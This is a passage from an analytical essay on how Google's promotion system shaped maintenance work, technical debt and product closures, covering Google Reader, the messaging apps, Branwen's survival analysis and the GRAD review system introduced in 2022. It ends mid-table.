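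Cutting maintenance frees time at once, but capability takes longer to fall, so for a while output rises and costs drop. Once capability falls, output drops below its old level, and managers usually respond by pushing people harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. They mention a software engineer who skips documentation to finish on time and later has to go back and fix bugs.

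To compare this with Google's promotion calendar, suppose, using invented numbers, that a team skips four weeks of maintenance every half-year, and each skipped round adds one week of repairs to every later half-year. The team gains four weeks in the first half-year, three in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. It breaks even in the fifth and loses time from the sixth onwards.

So for two years, every packet from that team would look better than it should. An engineer who needed six months or a year of strong work could be promoted and move to another team before the consequences appeared. The engineers who inherited the system would then have the weaker packets.

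The trap also works against anyone who tries to get out of it. When BP began a maintenance drive at its refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Pump failures eventually fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. If Google had been judging the refinery's engineers, a packet written after those first six months would have recorded mainly the extra cost. Lynch's numbers also got worse before anyone could see the benefit, partly because he had started detecting failures that the pipeline used to hide.

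Comparisons can provide evidence of harms avoided. The chemical company Du Pont ran a similar programme at some plants but not others. By the end of 1993, maintenance costs had fallen by an average of 20% at the plants in the programme and risen by 7% at 23 comparable plants. Such evidence is far more convincing than an engineer's word that things would have gone wrong. Du Pont could make this comparison because it had dozens of plants, whereas Lynch had only one pipeline.

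Neglected software probably deteriorates much as neglected refineries and chemical plants do, though perhaps at a different speed. Code doesn't rust, but it goes out of date as libraries, languages and the systems around it change. Google's chapter on retiring old systems describes obsolete ones that need growing amounts of upkeep and specialist knowledge. No public figures show how fast neglected systems at Google got worse.

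Repenning and Sterman think the trap eventually changes who runs an organisation. Companies that depend on last-minute rescues promote the people who carry them out, and those people tend to favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had got his own job this way. Many members of Google's committees had presumably won their own promotions with packets. If launches had made those packets strong, the members may have found launches the easiest achievements to recognise, without anyone telling them to prefer launches.

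## What engineers did in response, and what happened to maintenance

Critics use "promotion-driven development" to describe engineers passing over small fixes, overcomplicating work, creating more "leads", rewriting working systems, and leaving soon after a launch. The evidence is much better for some of these habits than for others. People who worked at Google have described engineers neglecting small fixes to pursue promotions. Google's engineers also describe rewrites and abandoned systems, but mostly attribute them to other causes.

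### Small fixes

The best first-hand account is by Warp's founder, whose Google Sheets team put off small fixes in favor of projects that would look better to a promotion committee. Many of the requests were for features Microsoft Excel already had.

The engineers in this account planned their work around how they guessed a promotion committee would judge it. None of them was refused promotion after presenting a year of bug fixes. Even if committees were fairer than the engineers believed, Sheets users would have waited just as long for better charts. Lynch's first refusal, after two years spent mostly on an old pipeline, suggests that the guess was reasonable.

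Small fixes also wait for reasons that have little to do with promotion. In late 2025, more than three years after Google replaced its Perf review system, engineer Lalit Maganti closed a request that had been open since 2021. The request was for Perfetto, a tool that helps developers find out why software runs slowly, and the work took one day. In *We stopped roadmap work for a week and fixed 189 bugs*, Maganti admits that managers and engineers both give such "papercut" bugs too little weight because it is easy to concentrate on making a big project succeed.

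### Complexity and titles

Former employees often complain online that Google promoted people for solving hard problems instead of useful ones. If that was true, engineers had a reason to make their work look harder than it was. Lynch's first promotion committee told him that he hadn't shown he could handle technical complexity. But a system can be complicated because the problem is complicated, and an outsider can rarely tell which complications an engineer added to make the work look harder.

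*Simplicity*, a chapter of the workbook by Google's reliability engineers, compares needless complexity to what economists call an externality, a burden that falls on someone else. The engineer who builds a complicated system may move on, and the people who work with it afterwards have to spend extra time on it. The chapter warns that engineers won't take on simplification projects they don't see as good for their careers, though it doesn't accuse anyone of adding complexity to win promotion.

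This warning deserves more weight than a typical complaint because employees wrote it in an official guide while they still worked at the company, and they had no grudge. It is still a judgement based on experience, without figures to support it.

Engineers outside Google also choose work for how it will look to strangers. Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues (2021), in *Résumé-Driven Development*, surveyed 591 software professionals, 558 in technical roles and 130 involved in hiring (some did both). Among the technical staff, 82% believed that using fashionable technologies at work would make them more attractive to future employers. They had some reason to, since 60% of the hiring staff agreed that trends influenced their job offers.

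The survey measured people's beliefs, so it doesn't show how often anyone chose a needlessly fashionable tool. It also concerns hiring rather than promotion, and recruiters have far less time than Google's committees had. *Resist the Hype! Practical Recommendations to Cope With Résumé-Driven Development* (2023) cites an average of seven seconds per résumé, while Lynch estimated that committees spent perhaps an hour per packet. Committees therefore had a better chance of noticing when an engineer had chosen a tool because it was fashionable. But an engineer might want a machine-learning project to impress a future employer as much as Google's committee, and changing the promotion system wouldn't remove that motive.

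The surplus of "leads" on the Sheets team is easier to connect to promotions. In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself*, Lynch says that leading a junior developer generally helped with promotion committees. Leadership was also an official requirement from L5 upwards, so engineers who looked for something to lead were meeting that requirement. The harm is less obvious than with skipped bug fixes, because an extra title does little harm unless the team can no longer tell who makes the decisions.

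### Rewrites and departures

Replacing an old system gives an engineer something to launch, while improving it may not. So critics suspect that engineers did some of Google's rewrites for their own benefit, though the best-documented case is harder to explain that way.

Google runs its software on Borg, a system that manages huge numbers of containers (isolated packages of software). Engineers designed a cleaner replacement called Omega, and *Simplicity*, written by Google's reliability engineers, describes how the planned switch went wrong. Borg kept changing while Omega was in development, so Omega never caught up. The engineers had been too pessimistic about improving Borg and too optimistic about Omega. They had also underestimated how hard it would be to move thousands of services, with millions of lines of configuration code, from one to the other. Google eventually put some of Omega's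 ideas into Borg and used many of them to start Kubernetes, an open-source container system.

The reliability engineers blame misjudgement and don't mention promotions. They advise anyone planning a rewrite to compare the new system with what the old one would become after the same amount of work. Omega also wasn't a waste, given how widely other companies now use Kubernetes. From outside, an honest but over-optimistic rewrite looks the same as one that somebody started to get promoted. A promotion calendar could still make the optimism worse, because the new design exists within months and the work of moving everyone to it comes later.

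In its chapter on retiring old systems, Google admits to having projects that people still use but nobody clearly owns. Sometimes the original owners have moved on to a successor and left the old system "chugging along in the basement", even though something critical still depends on it. Removing the old system almost always looks less important than the work it competes with.

In the chapter, Google blames engineers' preferences as well as its culture of shipping quickly. Many engineers like building and launching systems more than maintaining them. Some also get attached to what they have built, and have objected "I like this code!" when colleagues tried to delete obsolete code.

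Management also moved people and projects, as Lynch found, so a neglected system doesn't prove that somebody launched it, got promoted and left. It would help to know how long promoted engineers stayed with the systems they launched, compared with similar engineers who weren't promoted, but Google hasn't published those figures.

### People who left and people who stayed

Noam Bardin ran the navigation app Waze for 12 years, the last seven at Google, and left in early 2021. In Jewish Business News' *Former Waze CEO Noam Bardin On Google* (2021), he says that people in a large corporation use the product to advance their careers, because a promotion benefits them more financially than the product's growth does. The pay gap between L5 and L6 supports his claim, since even a very successful app would barely move the share price of a company as large as Google.

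Bardin had many other complaints, including that colleagues wouldn't miss yoga classes for meetings and that he couldn't easily replace people. According to *Waze CEO on his decision to leave Google* (Vidal, 2021), he thought that success in such companies meant being happy to answer the question of what you had done for users with "not much but I got promoted". He was too fed up to be a neutral witness, and as head of Waze he was describing his staff's motives, not his own.

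He suggested tying employees' shares to the performance of their product. Beck, in *Follow the Incentives Waze Edition*, replied that basing pay on narrow product measures in a large corporation creates perverse incentives too. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies the same. A Sheets engineer whose pay depended on user numbers might have neglected charts just as much, if better charts pleased existing users without attracting new ones.

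Ian Hickson left Google in 2023 after 18 years. In passages quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ian Hickson* (2023), he attributes many of the company's problems to a lack of visionary leadership from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and describes a spreading layer of "inept middle management". If he is right, better promotion committees wouldn't have helped much, because poor managers would still have decided what engineers built.

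Other engineers who left were happier. A Chrome engineer who retired after 11 years, mostly spent on web standards, wrote on domenic.me of being "always free to choose my own projects". This is a useful counterexample because standards work is slow and foundational. *Bye Google hi Microsoft* (jmmv.dev, 2020) still describes Google as an awesome place to work but acknowledges that this might depend on the team. Differences between teams would explain a lot of the disagreement among these accounts.

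Maganti, who still works at Google, makes the fullest case that an engineer can prosper by looking after one system for years. *Why I Ignore The Spotlight as a Staff Engineer* describes almost a decade of work on internal tools that the public never sees. Senior engineers on teams such as Pixel and Chrome rely on the tools and will say so in a promotion packet. Maganti's team also counts the bugs that other engineers fix with its tools and the share of engineers who use them. In the worked example's terms, this raises the documented share of maintenance, because the people who benefit can vouch for the work.

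Staying on the same team also gave Maganti the chance to build something new, which changing teams in 2023 would have ruled out. Early that year, Maganti noticed that teams across Google were struggling to process very large collections of performance recordings. After most of a year of prototypes and conversations with those teams, Maganti and colleagues launched Bigtrace, which now handles more than two billion recordings a month.

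This is a good argument for staying put but weaker evidence that maintenance alone wins promotion, because Bigtrace was a launch. Maganti reached Senior Staff only in April 2025, so that promotion doesn't show how the committees of the 2010s would have judged the same record. Few maintainers have users who can write to a committee. The people who wanted better charts in Sheets, for example, were customers outside Google.

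All these accounts come from a biased sample. People who feel cheated have more reason to write a leaving essay or an anonymous comment than people who got promoted. Essays by people who stayed have the opposite bias, because those who did badly have often left. Osmani (2026), a long-serving employee, is closer to the middle in *21 Lessons From 14 Years at Google*. He thinks the engineers who thrive aren't always the best programmers and have learned to handle the people and politics around the code.

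The same stories also get repeated, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Alves (2023), in *Making the bug fixes count*, treats it as well known that big technology companies reward "impactful" projects over polish, and illustrates this with the Sheets story. But Alves, an engineering head at another company, has never worked at one of those big companies, and the Sheets story comes from one former manager, even though several articles repeat it.

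Google could have answered the question with its own records by sorting old promotion packets by how much maintenance they contained, comparing success rates at each level, and checking how many maintainers never applied. Bock's team calculated promotion rates by office and product area, so the method was familiar. No public data compare promotion rates by type of work.

### What Google measured

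Since 2018, a quarterly Google survey has asked engineers how much unnecessary complexity and technical debt hinder them. To learn what engineers meant by technical debt, Jaspan and Green interviewed experts and drafted lists of causes and remedies for the survey. They grouped the answers that tended to go together and revised the list until fewer than 2% of engineers chose "other", which gave them ten categories.

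Engineers most often complained about migrations, either needed or in progress, followed by poor documentation and poor testing. Several less common complaints sound like the results of promotion-driven development, including code that was rushed or built as a demo, dead code nobody removed, projects inherited from people who had left, and abandoned migrations that leave a team maintaining two versions. But the survey asked engineers what was slowing them down, not why their predecessors had left these problems. Google's migrations are also partly a sign of ambition, since many companies couldn't attempt changes on that scale.

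The share of engineers who felt moderately to extremely hindered by technical debt then fell substantially, and by 2023 most said it hindered them slightly or not at all. Jaspan and Green call this the largest shift in five years of running the survey. The shift is awkward for the critics, because most of it must have happened while Perf was still in place. Google reduced the problem by other means, whatever promotion committees rewarded.

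The evidence for this drop is limited. Jaspan and Green give no percentages for it and had no comparison group. They invited a third of engineers each quarter and about a third of those replied, so roughly 11% of engineers answered each survey. They were also reporting on an effort that their own findings had helped to start.

A bigger limitation is that the survey measured what bothers engineers. Engineers save their own time by fixing tests that keep failing, but they gain nothing similar from fixing a confusing menu in Sheets. Technical debt could therefore fall across the company while users kept waiting for fixes like that.

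A more direct measure would be how engineers spend their weeks. *EngThrive* (2026) reports that Microsoft asks its developers to estimate how their time divides between new features and improvements, maintenance and operations, and overhead such as meetings. Google has published no such split. If it had asked its engineers this before and after May 2022, it could have seen whether a new promotion system changed the split.

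### Careers in reliability engineering

Site reliability engineers do more maintenance than most engineers. Google warns them in its chapter on toil, meaning routine operational work, that their career progress "will slow down or grind to a halt" if they spend too little time on projects. Google also cautions that if they are too willing to take on toil, developers on other teams will hand over more of their own routine work.

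Some maintenance work is unavoidable. In each rotation, an engineer spends one week as the first person to respond to problems and another as the backup. That takes up 33% of each engineer's time on a team of six, and 25% on a team of eight. Engineers on small teams therefore have less time for the projects that count towards promotion.

Google responded by capping toil, a limit it promised to new recruits, rather than by making repetitive work count for more. The rest of the time was for engineering, which included automating the repetitive work or improving reliability. This cleverly turned maintenance into something an engineer could describe in a promotion packet, but it left little reward for whoever answered the alerts in the meantime, which is why the chapter tells managers to spread that work among engineers.

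The advice dates from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, published about a decade ago, so it describes the Perf years. Google has since published a completely rewritten second edition.

### What Google tried

Google's oldest remedy was to give some maintenance work its own career track. Dice's *How Google Tests Its Massive Infrastructure* (2016) recounts that Google created separate tracks for test engineers, release engineers and site reliability engineers, and later split testing in two. Test engineers tested the software, while "software engineers in test" built the frameworks for automated testing. Google's testing staff credited this split with faster and more consistent tests, but that is their own assessment.

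The promotion ladder for product managers, who help decide what a team builds, can also make the problem worse. Maganti says it rewards "splashy external launches", and that the Perfetto team has struggled to recruit product managers as a result. A product manager on that ladder could push a product team to launch even if none of its engineers cared about promotion.

Google also tried recognition. People who delete large amounts of code get a "Zombie Code Slayer" badge on its intranet, and employees can give one another small cash awards called peer bonuses. Both are pleasant to receive but are much smaller rewards than a promotion. The Code Health group went further and made code health work part of some people's jobs. Kanat-Alexander contrasts this with most companies, where the effort depends on "some random good citizen" and stops when that person leaves or gets busy.

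The programme behind the fall in technical debt offered classes, tools for finding problems such as missing tests, and a scale for rating how well a team manages its debt. Teams at the bottom of the scale only react to problems, perhaps with an occasional clean-up, while teams at the top make managing debt part of their daily routine. Of these remedies, only this programme has survey results to support it, although nobody can say which part helped.

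Alves tried an easier approach at another company by telling the whole department why each person had been promoted. If some of the reasons were about mentoring or cleanup, engineers would see that there was more than one way to get promoted. The most cynical engineers said they were pleased. Alves doesn't report whether anyone then did more maintenance. At Google, publishing the reasons would have tested the Sheets team's guess about what committees wanted.

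Maganti gives the most detailed public account of a remedy. Roughly once a quarter, a group of about 45 engineers holds a "fixit", a week in which it stops all its usual work to fix small bugs. In the last one of 2025, 40 people fixed 189 bugs, nearly one per person per working day. Four such weeks take up about 8% of an engineer's year, close to the 10% of project time that *Simplicity* suggests reserving for simplification.

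Fixing a bug earns one, two or four points, and there are T-shirts for achievements such as fixing the most annoying bug. The scores never count in performance reviews. "The moment they do, people will start gaming it," Maganti writes. This fits the multitask model well. Since everyone has stopped working on launches, no better-rewarded work competes for their time, and they can fix bugs because they enjoy it.

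Maganti says the product feels noticeably better after each fixit and that users have commented on the improvement. There is no count of new bugs arriving between fixits, so it isn't clear whether the backlog is shrinking. The format also excludes the hardest maintenance, such as the work on Lynch's old pipeline, because no bug may take more than two days. The group adopted that rule after one engineer spent an entire fixit and the following week on a single problem.

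AI is now making some fixes much faster. Google's *Google's Chrome stronger with every update* says that language models now draft candidate fixes for most of the browser's security vulnerabilities, and that other AI agents review the fixes and write tests, which can save developers weeks. TweakTown's *Google's AI patched more Chrome bugs in two releases* reports that two versions of Chrome released in June 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than Google had fixed in two years, and that one of the bugs was 13 years old. Fixing security bugs was always easier to justify than fixing papercuts, because a company can count security bugs and attackers can exploit them. But Maganti also used AI in the fixit, including for an improvement that took an hour. When a fix takes an hour instead of a day, it takes much less time away from work that would help an engineer get promoted.

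## Closed products and how far promotions explain them

Critics of Google's promotion system often point to its closed products. They say an engineer launches a product, wins a promotion and moves on, and Google then closes the product because nobody is left to look after it. Analytics India Magazine's *Another Product Joins the Google Graveyard* calls this cycle "Launch, Promo, and Abandon" and says many employees have described it.

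That story conflates two decisions. Engineers and their managers have a lot of say over which products get started and who maintains them, but executives decide which to close. Promotions could have had a large effect on starting and maintaining products and hardly any on closing them.

### How many products Google has closed

The best-known record of Google's closed products is Killed by Google, a website that lists them and how long each one lasted. It listed 194 products at the end of the 2010s, according to the essay *What we can learn from a decade of dead Google projects*, and 285 in June 2023, according to MetaFilter's *Another stroll through the Google Graveyard* (2023). In mid-2026, sheets.works' *Did you use these?* counted 306 products on the list closed since 2006, with an average life of 5.2 years.

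The list of closed products has grown by about seven a year since mid-2023, half its long-run average of 14. The review system Google introduced in 2022 probably doesn't explain the slowdown, because most products old enough to close in those years had launched before it.

Anyone can propose an entry for the list, and the criteria for inclusion are loose. The list includes Tez, a payments app in India that Google renamed Google Pay, and Writely, the word processor that became Google Docs. It also includes Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google never released, a free price plan for Google's office software, and several programming contests. Sparrow, an email app, is listed because Google bought the company and then stopped work on the app.

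The sheets.works list also leaves out some closures. It has 49 for 2011 and 2012 together, but when Urs Hölzle, a senior vice president, announced a batch of closures in March 2013, he said they brought the total since 2011 to 70 features or services (Hölzle, 2013, *A second spring of cleaning*). His count included small items, such as parts of a programming tool, that few people outside Google would call products.

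### A survival study of Google's products

An average life of 5.2 years is a poor guide to how long an open product will last, because it covers only closed products. The Guardian journalist Charles Arthur had the same problem in 2013, when he calculated that 39 closed products had lasted an average of 1,459 days, or four years. The writer Gwern Branwen then added products that were still open. Branwen's *Predicting Google closures* (2013) covers 350 products launched by March 2013, of which Google had closed 123, or 35%.

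Branwen used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. Suppose a company has ten products and closes two in their first year, so 80% survive that year. Two of the remaining eight are only a year old when the study ends, so they count toward the first year's survival rate but not the second's. If one of the other six closes in its second year, five-sixths survive that year. The chance of lasting two years is then 0.8 × 5/6, or about 67%.

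In general, the chance of surviving to age t is:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here d₁ is the number of products that close at the earliest age at which any product closes, and n₁ is the number still open and under observation just before that age. The later terms are defined the same way for each later closing age up to t.

By this method, half of Google's products would close within 2,824 days, or 7.7 years. That is how long Google Reader lasted, because the method always puts the midpoint at an age at which some product closed. The true figure could be as low as 5.7 years, and too few products had closed to set an upper limit.

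The risk of closure was highest early in a product's life and levelled off after about 2,000 days. Only products from Google's earlier years had reached that age, though, and Google may have treated them differently.

To see what made closure more likely, Branwen used a Cox model, which assumes that each feature of a product multiplies its risk by a fixed amount at every age:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

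h(t) is the risk that a product closes at age t, and h₀(t) is that risk for a product with none of the features. Each x is a feature, such as whether the product earns money, and each b is the strength of that feature's effect on the risk.

Social products had nearly twice the risk of being shut down that others had, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.2 times. Products that earned money directly had about 16% less risk, but the range was wide enough that revenue may have made no difference. Products with ten times as many Google hits had roughly half the risk. That link is the strongest in the study but also the least trustworthy, because Branwen counted the hits after the closures, when surviving products had had more time to collect them.

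The model was right 68 to 73% of the time, not much better than the 65% accuracy of assuming that every product was still open. The data doesn't record who built each product, whether they were promoted or when they left, so it can't be used to test directly whether promotions explain the closures.

Branwen also published forecasts of whether 15 well-known products would survive the five years to March 2018. The model's probabilities implied that between 11 and 12 would, and Branwen's own guesses implied about 12. All but one survived. The exception was Project Glass, Google's computer in a pair of glasses, which the model had given a 37% chance. Google+, the company's social network, was still open then but closed about a year later.

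The model did less well on the harder test of picking out the riskiest and safest products. Schemer, the product it rated riskiest, closed within a year, but Google Correlate and Cloud Messaging, also among the ten riskiest, lasted until 2019. Another of the ten, Hotpot, had already closed in 2011 according to Killed by Google, so the data contained mistakes. Picasa, a photo organiser that the model rated among the ten safest, closed about three years later. Branwen had doubted that rating because Google was already neglecting the product.

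### Google Reader

Google Reader, launched in 2005, is the most famous and best-documented closure. It collected new posts from the websites a person followed. Executives doubted it from the start. Its creator, Chris Wetherell, told the technology writer Om Malik that management had threatened to cancel it before launch if it was late. A sign in the office counted the days since the last threat of cancellation, and the number was almost always zero.

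Google Reader had more than 30 million users at its peak and a team of about a dozen, according to 9to5Google's *An interesting look back at why Google Reader was killed 10 years* (2023). Executives wanted hundreds of millions of users. Nick Baum, an early product manager, told the news site AllThingsD that a consumer product with no revenue wasn't worth doing at Google unless it would reach 100 million users.

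Brian Shih, who became Reader's product manager in 2008, wrote that once a year from 2008 to 2010 management threatened to move the team to other social products, the last of which was Google+. Shih says most of Reader's engineers chose not to join Google+, while 9to5Google says Google+ poached many of them. If Shih is right, most of the engineers stayed with an old product instead of moving to a new one that the company's leaders cared about, which is the opposite of what critics of the promotion system would expect.

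In early 2011, Reader went into maintenance mode, which meant fixing only critical problems. Mihai Parparita, a Reader engineer, kept making small repairs in his 20 percent time. In persistent.info's *10th Anniversary of Google Reader Shutdown* (2023), he recalls that after he announced one of them on Reader's Twitter account, a marketing employee told him that Vic Gundotra, the executive in charge of Google+, wanted to limit communication about Reader so that users wouldn't think anyone was still working on it.

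Google announced on 13 March 2013 that it would close Reader, and shut it down on 1 July. Hölzle said the reasons were that usage had declined and Google needed to focus. Shih thought Google had caused some of the decline by replacing Reader's sharing features with those of Google+, after which sharing never recovered.

Alan Green, the last engineer on Reader, gave Parparita a different explanation over lunch that June. Parparita wrote it down and later published it in *Google Reader Shutdown Tidbits* (persistent.info, 2024). Green said Google's infrastructure had changed so much that engineers could no longer release a new version of Reader. He didn't think politics had mattered, because leaving the service running would have been the easiest political choice. A smaller problem was that Reader still held data from deleted accounts.

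*Another Reason Google Reader Died*, the AllThingsD report, put more weight on legal reasons. Google had recently paid $22.5 million and $7 million to settle privacy cases and wanted every team to have staff responsible for compliance. Reader had no product manager or full-time engineer, and the company didn't want to hire people for it. Critics who argue that keeping Reader would have cost only a little server time leave out the cost of making neglected software safe to run.

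There is some evidence, from anonymous sources, that career incentives contributed to Google Reader's closure. BuzzFeed's *Google Reader Died Because No One Would Run It* cites several people close to the company who said Reader lacked an engineering lead, partly because nobody volunteered and partly because Google's leaders weren't looking for one. Working on Reader "wasn't going to get them anywhere with Page", meaning Larry Page, the chief executive. But since engineers wanted to impress Page, a better promotion committee wouldn't have changed what he cared about.

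The only promotion in Parparita's notes is one that Green asked for. Several directors and vice presidents had refused to sign the announcement because they expected a lot of hate for it. The public relations staff kept asking Green, who finally said he would sign if Google made him a director. He heard no more about it, and Hölzle signed.

### The messaging apps

Google's messaging apps look like better evidence for the promotion explanation, because the company kept launching new ones before retiring the old ones. Gizmodo's *Google's Long History of Messaging App Rebrands, Pivots, and Retirements* counts more than a dozen over about 15 years, many of them overlapping.

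Google's first messaging app was Google Talk, released in 2005. Google+ then added a chat service called Huddle, later renamed Messenger, and a video service called Hangouts. Engadget's *Why Google can't stop making messaging apps* (2016) describes the resulting overlap, with two apps for everything while many people still used text messages. In 2013, Google tried to fix this with a single new app, also called Hangouts.

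In 2016, three years after launching Hangouts, Google split messaging up again with Spaces for group discussions, Allo for text and Duo for video calls. Spaces lasted nine months, Allo more than two years and Duo almost six. Hangouts closed in 2022 after more than nine years. Google still had at least five ways to send a message in 2026, including Google Chat and Google Messages.

Google explained the split at the time. A representative told The Ringer (2016) that Hangouts served "productivity and group scenarios", while Allo and Duo were single-purpose phone apps. Nick Fox, the vice president responsible, told Fortune (2016) that separating text from video would "allow them both to be great apps".

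In 2016, according to VentureBeat, the same group under Fox managed Hangouts, Allo, Duo and Messenger, the text-message app on Android phones. Fox defended the overlap between the apps as a strategy, so rivalry between teams that each wanted a launch probably doesn't explain it, at least for that year.

Rickard's *Why Does Google Kill So Many Products?* suggests that Google never settled whether messaging belonged with its office software, its consumer apps or Android. Rickard used to work at Google but claims no inside knowledge. Moving messaging from one group to another could produce a new app each time, whatever engineers wanted.

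The idea that people started Google's messaging apps to get promoted is a guess. Engineers and managers on Allo may well have cited its launch in a promotion case, but that would be ordinary and wouldn't show that anyone started Allo for that reason.

### Doppl and Area 120

Two of the five products that Google closed in the first half of 2026 were less than two years old. One was Pixel Studio, an image generator on Google's phones. The other was Doppl, an experimental app from Google Labs that let people try on clothes virtually, using a model of themselves built from a photo. Doppl launched in June 2025 and closed on 30 April 2026.

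Killed by Google doesn't record who decided to close Doppl or why. The simplest guess is that Doppl was an experiment that ended. The promotion committees described earlier can't be responsible, because Google had replaced Perf three years before Doppl launched. Doppl's engineers could still have wanted a launch for their next promotion.

Area 120, Google's older unit for experiments, is a more useful case because someone has described its promotion incentives. Google set it up in 2016 to let employees work full time on their own ideas. Several of its products are on the list of closures, including CallJoy, which answered phone calls for small businesses. In early 2023, Google laid off most of Area 120's staff and moved the rest into Labs. Clay Bavor, the executive who ran Labs, told staff that new products needed a more "opinionated and focused" approach.

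A former member told The Verge that Area 120 needed help from Google's main product divisions, including their lawyers, to launch anything, but that nobody in those divisions would "ever get promoted for letting an Area 120 project launch". In this single anonymous account, the promotion system got in the way of new products because it gave engineers an incentive to launch their own work and none to help with anyone else's.

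### Rival explanations

At least five factors besides promotions could plausibly explain why Google closes so many products. Each would lead to a different pattern in which products close and when.

| Explanation | When products should close | Which products should close | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion-driven launches | A few years after launch, with no company-wide peaks | New products whose first engineers have left | Early closures fit, but there are no data on staff moves |
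| Deliberate experimentation | Early, and at a steady rate | Cheap, unproven products | Fits Doppl, but not Reader or Hangouts |
| Too small for Google | When growth stalls | Products with few users or little revenue | Fits Reader; the statistical link with revenue is weak |
| Reorganisation from above | In bursts, after a change of leader or strategy | Products outside the new priorities | Fits 2011–12 and Reader |
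| Cost cutting | In bursts, when budgets tighten | Products that cost more than they earn | Fits Area 120, but closures didn't surge after 2015 |
| Legal risk | Soon after a fine, lawsuit or data breach | Products that hold personal data | A smaller factor for Reader |

The timing of closures is the best evidence that executives made the decisions. sheets.works counts 49 closures in 2011 and 2012 and 37 in 2019, a total of 86 in three years, as many as in the six years from 2013 to 2018. Closures first jumped after Larry Page returned as chief executive in April 2011. Steve Jobs had advised him to pick five products and drop the rest, and that July Page said he wanted "more wood behind fewer arrows". Google held promotions twice a year throughout, so they can't explain why closures jumped in particular years.

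Closures also clustered in September and in March and April. A former employee on Hacker News' *Predicting Google Product Shutdowns* (2013) suggested that interns return to university in September, leaving projects nobody wants to own, and that people quit around the time of the annual bonus. As in the promotion explanation, products close when their builders leave, but here the builders are quitting Google or finishing an internship. The timing may also mean little, because Google often announced closures in batches. Reader's announcement, for example, covered seven other items.

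Cost cutting explains the timing of the closures less well. Rickard links them to the arrival of Ruth Porat, who brought tighter financial discipline to Google in 2015. But closures stayed at their usual rate of about 14 a year until 2019, so any effect of her arrival took four years to appear.

The case for deliberate experimentation, in which a company launches many products in the hope that one succeeds, is stronger. For most of the 2010s, Google worked in small teams and gave them more resources as they grew, so trying a product for a year or two required little investment. Under this approach, the risk of closure should be highest early in a product's life, as Branwen found. But engineers launching products to get promoted would produce a similar pattern.

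Google's size also helps explain the closures, and why outsiders find them so baffling. Baum thought Reader would have been viable as a start-up. Rickard guesses that Google mainly wants products that lead people to its search engine, such as a browser or maps, and that Reader didn't do enough of this. Google's experiments also attract millions of users whether or not they are good, so far more people notice when one fails.

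### Starting products and closing them

Judging by these cases, promotions had little to do with decisions to close products. Executives moved Reader's staff to other projects before shutting it down, and they cut Area 120 during layoffs. Engineers may have made some closures easier by leaving products without an owner, but executives could have assigned someone else, as Google did when it gave Lynch's team an undocumented system the company still needed.

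A more plausible claim is that promotions led Google to start too many products and then neglect them. The former Sheets leader remembered managers creating competing products while older ones languished. But Google's leaders also wanted many launches, and the closure figures don't show how much their wishes mattered compared with those of engineers.

Promotion-driven neglect and closure also don't always go together. The best account of engineers neglecting a product for the sake of promotions concerns Google Sheets, which is still open. The best-documented closure is Reader, where executives were responsible for most of the withholding of resources. Branwen also found products, such as Google Alerts, that had decayed for years without closing, and recorded them as alive. Most of the harm from promotion-driven neglect may therefore be in products that people still use, which a list of closures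 would miss.

Products launched since 2022 could eventually provide a better test. If the old promotion system caused many of the weak launches, and the new one has reduced that incentive, a smaller share of recent products should close at any given age. Survival analysis would suit this comparison because many of these products are still open. The test would need several more years of data and a way to account for other changes at Google, including the rush to launch AI products.

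## The GRAD review system since 2022

GRAD replaced Perf in May 2022. It cut the paperwork and gave managers a larger part in promotions, which should help engineers whose work is hard to explain to strangers. Google introduced it to save time and improve morale, though, not to help those engineers. The company has since changed ratings and pay several times, partly to limit senior promotions and partly to pay its strongest performers more.

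### The survey behind the change

Pichai told staff about GRAD on 4 May 2022. He said only 53% of employees had called the old reviews "time well spent" in surveys, according to The Information. He also wanted the new ratings to recognise that "most Googlers are doing great work".

Some outlets got the figure wrong. SightsIn Plus' *Google rolls out new performance review plan* reversed the result, reporting that 53% of employees opposed the reviews. Dice's *Google GRAD Review System* (2022) reported that 47% called them a waste of time. That 47% is everyone outside the 53%, and some of them may have had mixed feelings. Berger's *Googlers hated their performance review process* (2022) gives the correct figure.

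About half the staff were content with how the old reviews used their time. That figure doesn't measure whether they thought promotions were fair, or whether people who did maintenance were unhappier than other staff. In its public announcement, Google said it had looked at employee feedback, research and other companies' practices. It mentioned fairness and consistency but not launches or maintenance. Meta had already cut its reviews to one a year, so Google was also following a trend.

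### A year under GRAD

At the start of the year, an employee and their manager agree on what the employee should achieve. They have check-ins during the year, including one about learning and career development. Berger pointed out in 2022 that Google hadn't made clear how a check-in differed from an evaluation.

The most detailed public description comes from an unofficial guide by Taro, based on engineers' reports. According to the guide, managers typically write a plan for each engineer of what would earn the middle rating, Significant Impact. They keep the plan in an internal tool and revise it every quarter.

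The annual review runs from December to March. Engineers review their own work, and managers ask colleagues for feedback and summarise it. A committee then compares engineers at the same level and agrees on a rating for each, much as groups of managers did under Perf.

A manager who expects to give someone one of the two lowest ratings is supposed to warn them first, in a meeting called a support check-in. Google told The New York Times that not every such meeting leads to a low rating. The highest rating, Transformative Impact, is for people who have "achieved the near-impossible", according to Hale in *Google is overhauling its employee performance systems*. Few people seem likely to reach it by keeping an old system healthy. Significant Impact is more realistic for a maintainer, especially if the manager has put maintenance in the plan.

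In the lawsuit Romero reported on, the executive also says Google asked her in 2026 to write parts of her self-assessment with an internal AI tool. Such a tool could help people who did badly under Perf because they were modest or wrote clumsily, but it couldn't supply evidence that nobody had recorded.

### Who decides promotions

Reports on GRAD seem to disagree about who decides promotions. Ryan, in *Google rethinks employee reviews and promotions process*, says management would mainly decide them, rather than a group of managers and peers, as before. Taro instead describes a committee.

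In a March 2023 staff email, Google called its promotion process "manager-led" and told employees that their managers would nominate them when they were ready, according to Love (2023), *Google warns of fewer promotions in 2023*. The manager then writes what Taro calls a "next-level assessment", which explains why the person is ready for a higher level, and takes the case to a committee. Unlike under Perf, the manager sits on that committee. A manager therefore can't promote anyone alone but strongly influences who gets considered and what the other members hear.

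| | Perf, until 2022 | GRAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Twice a year | Once a year |
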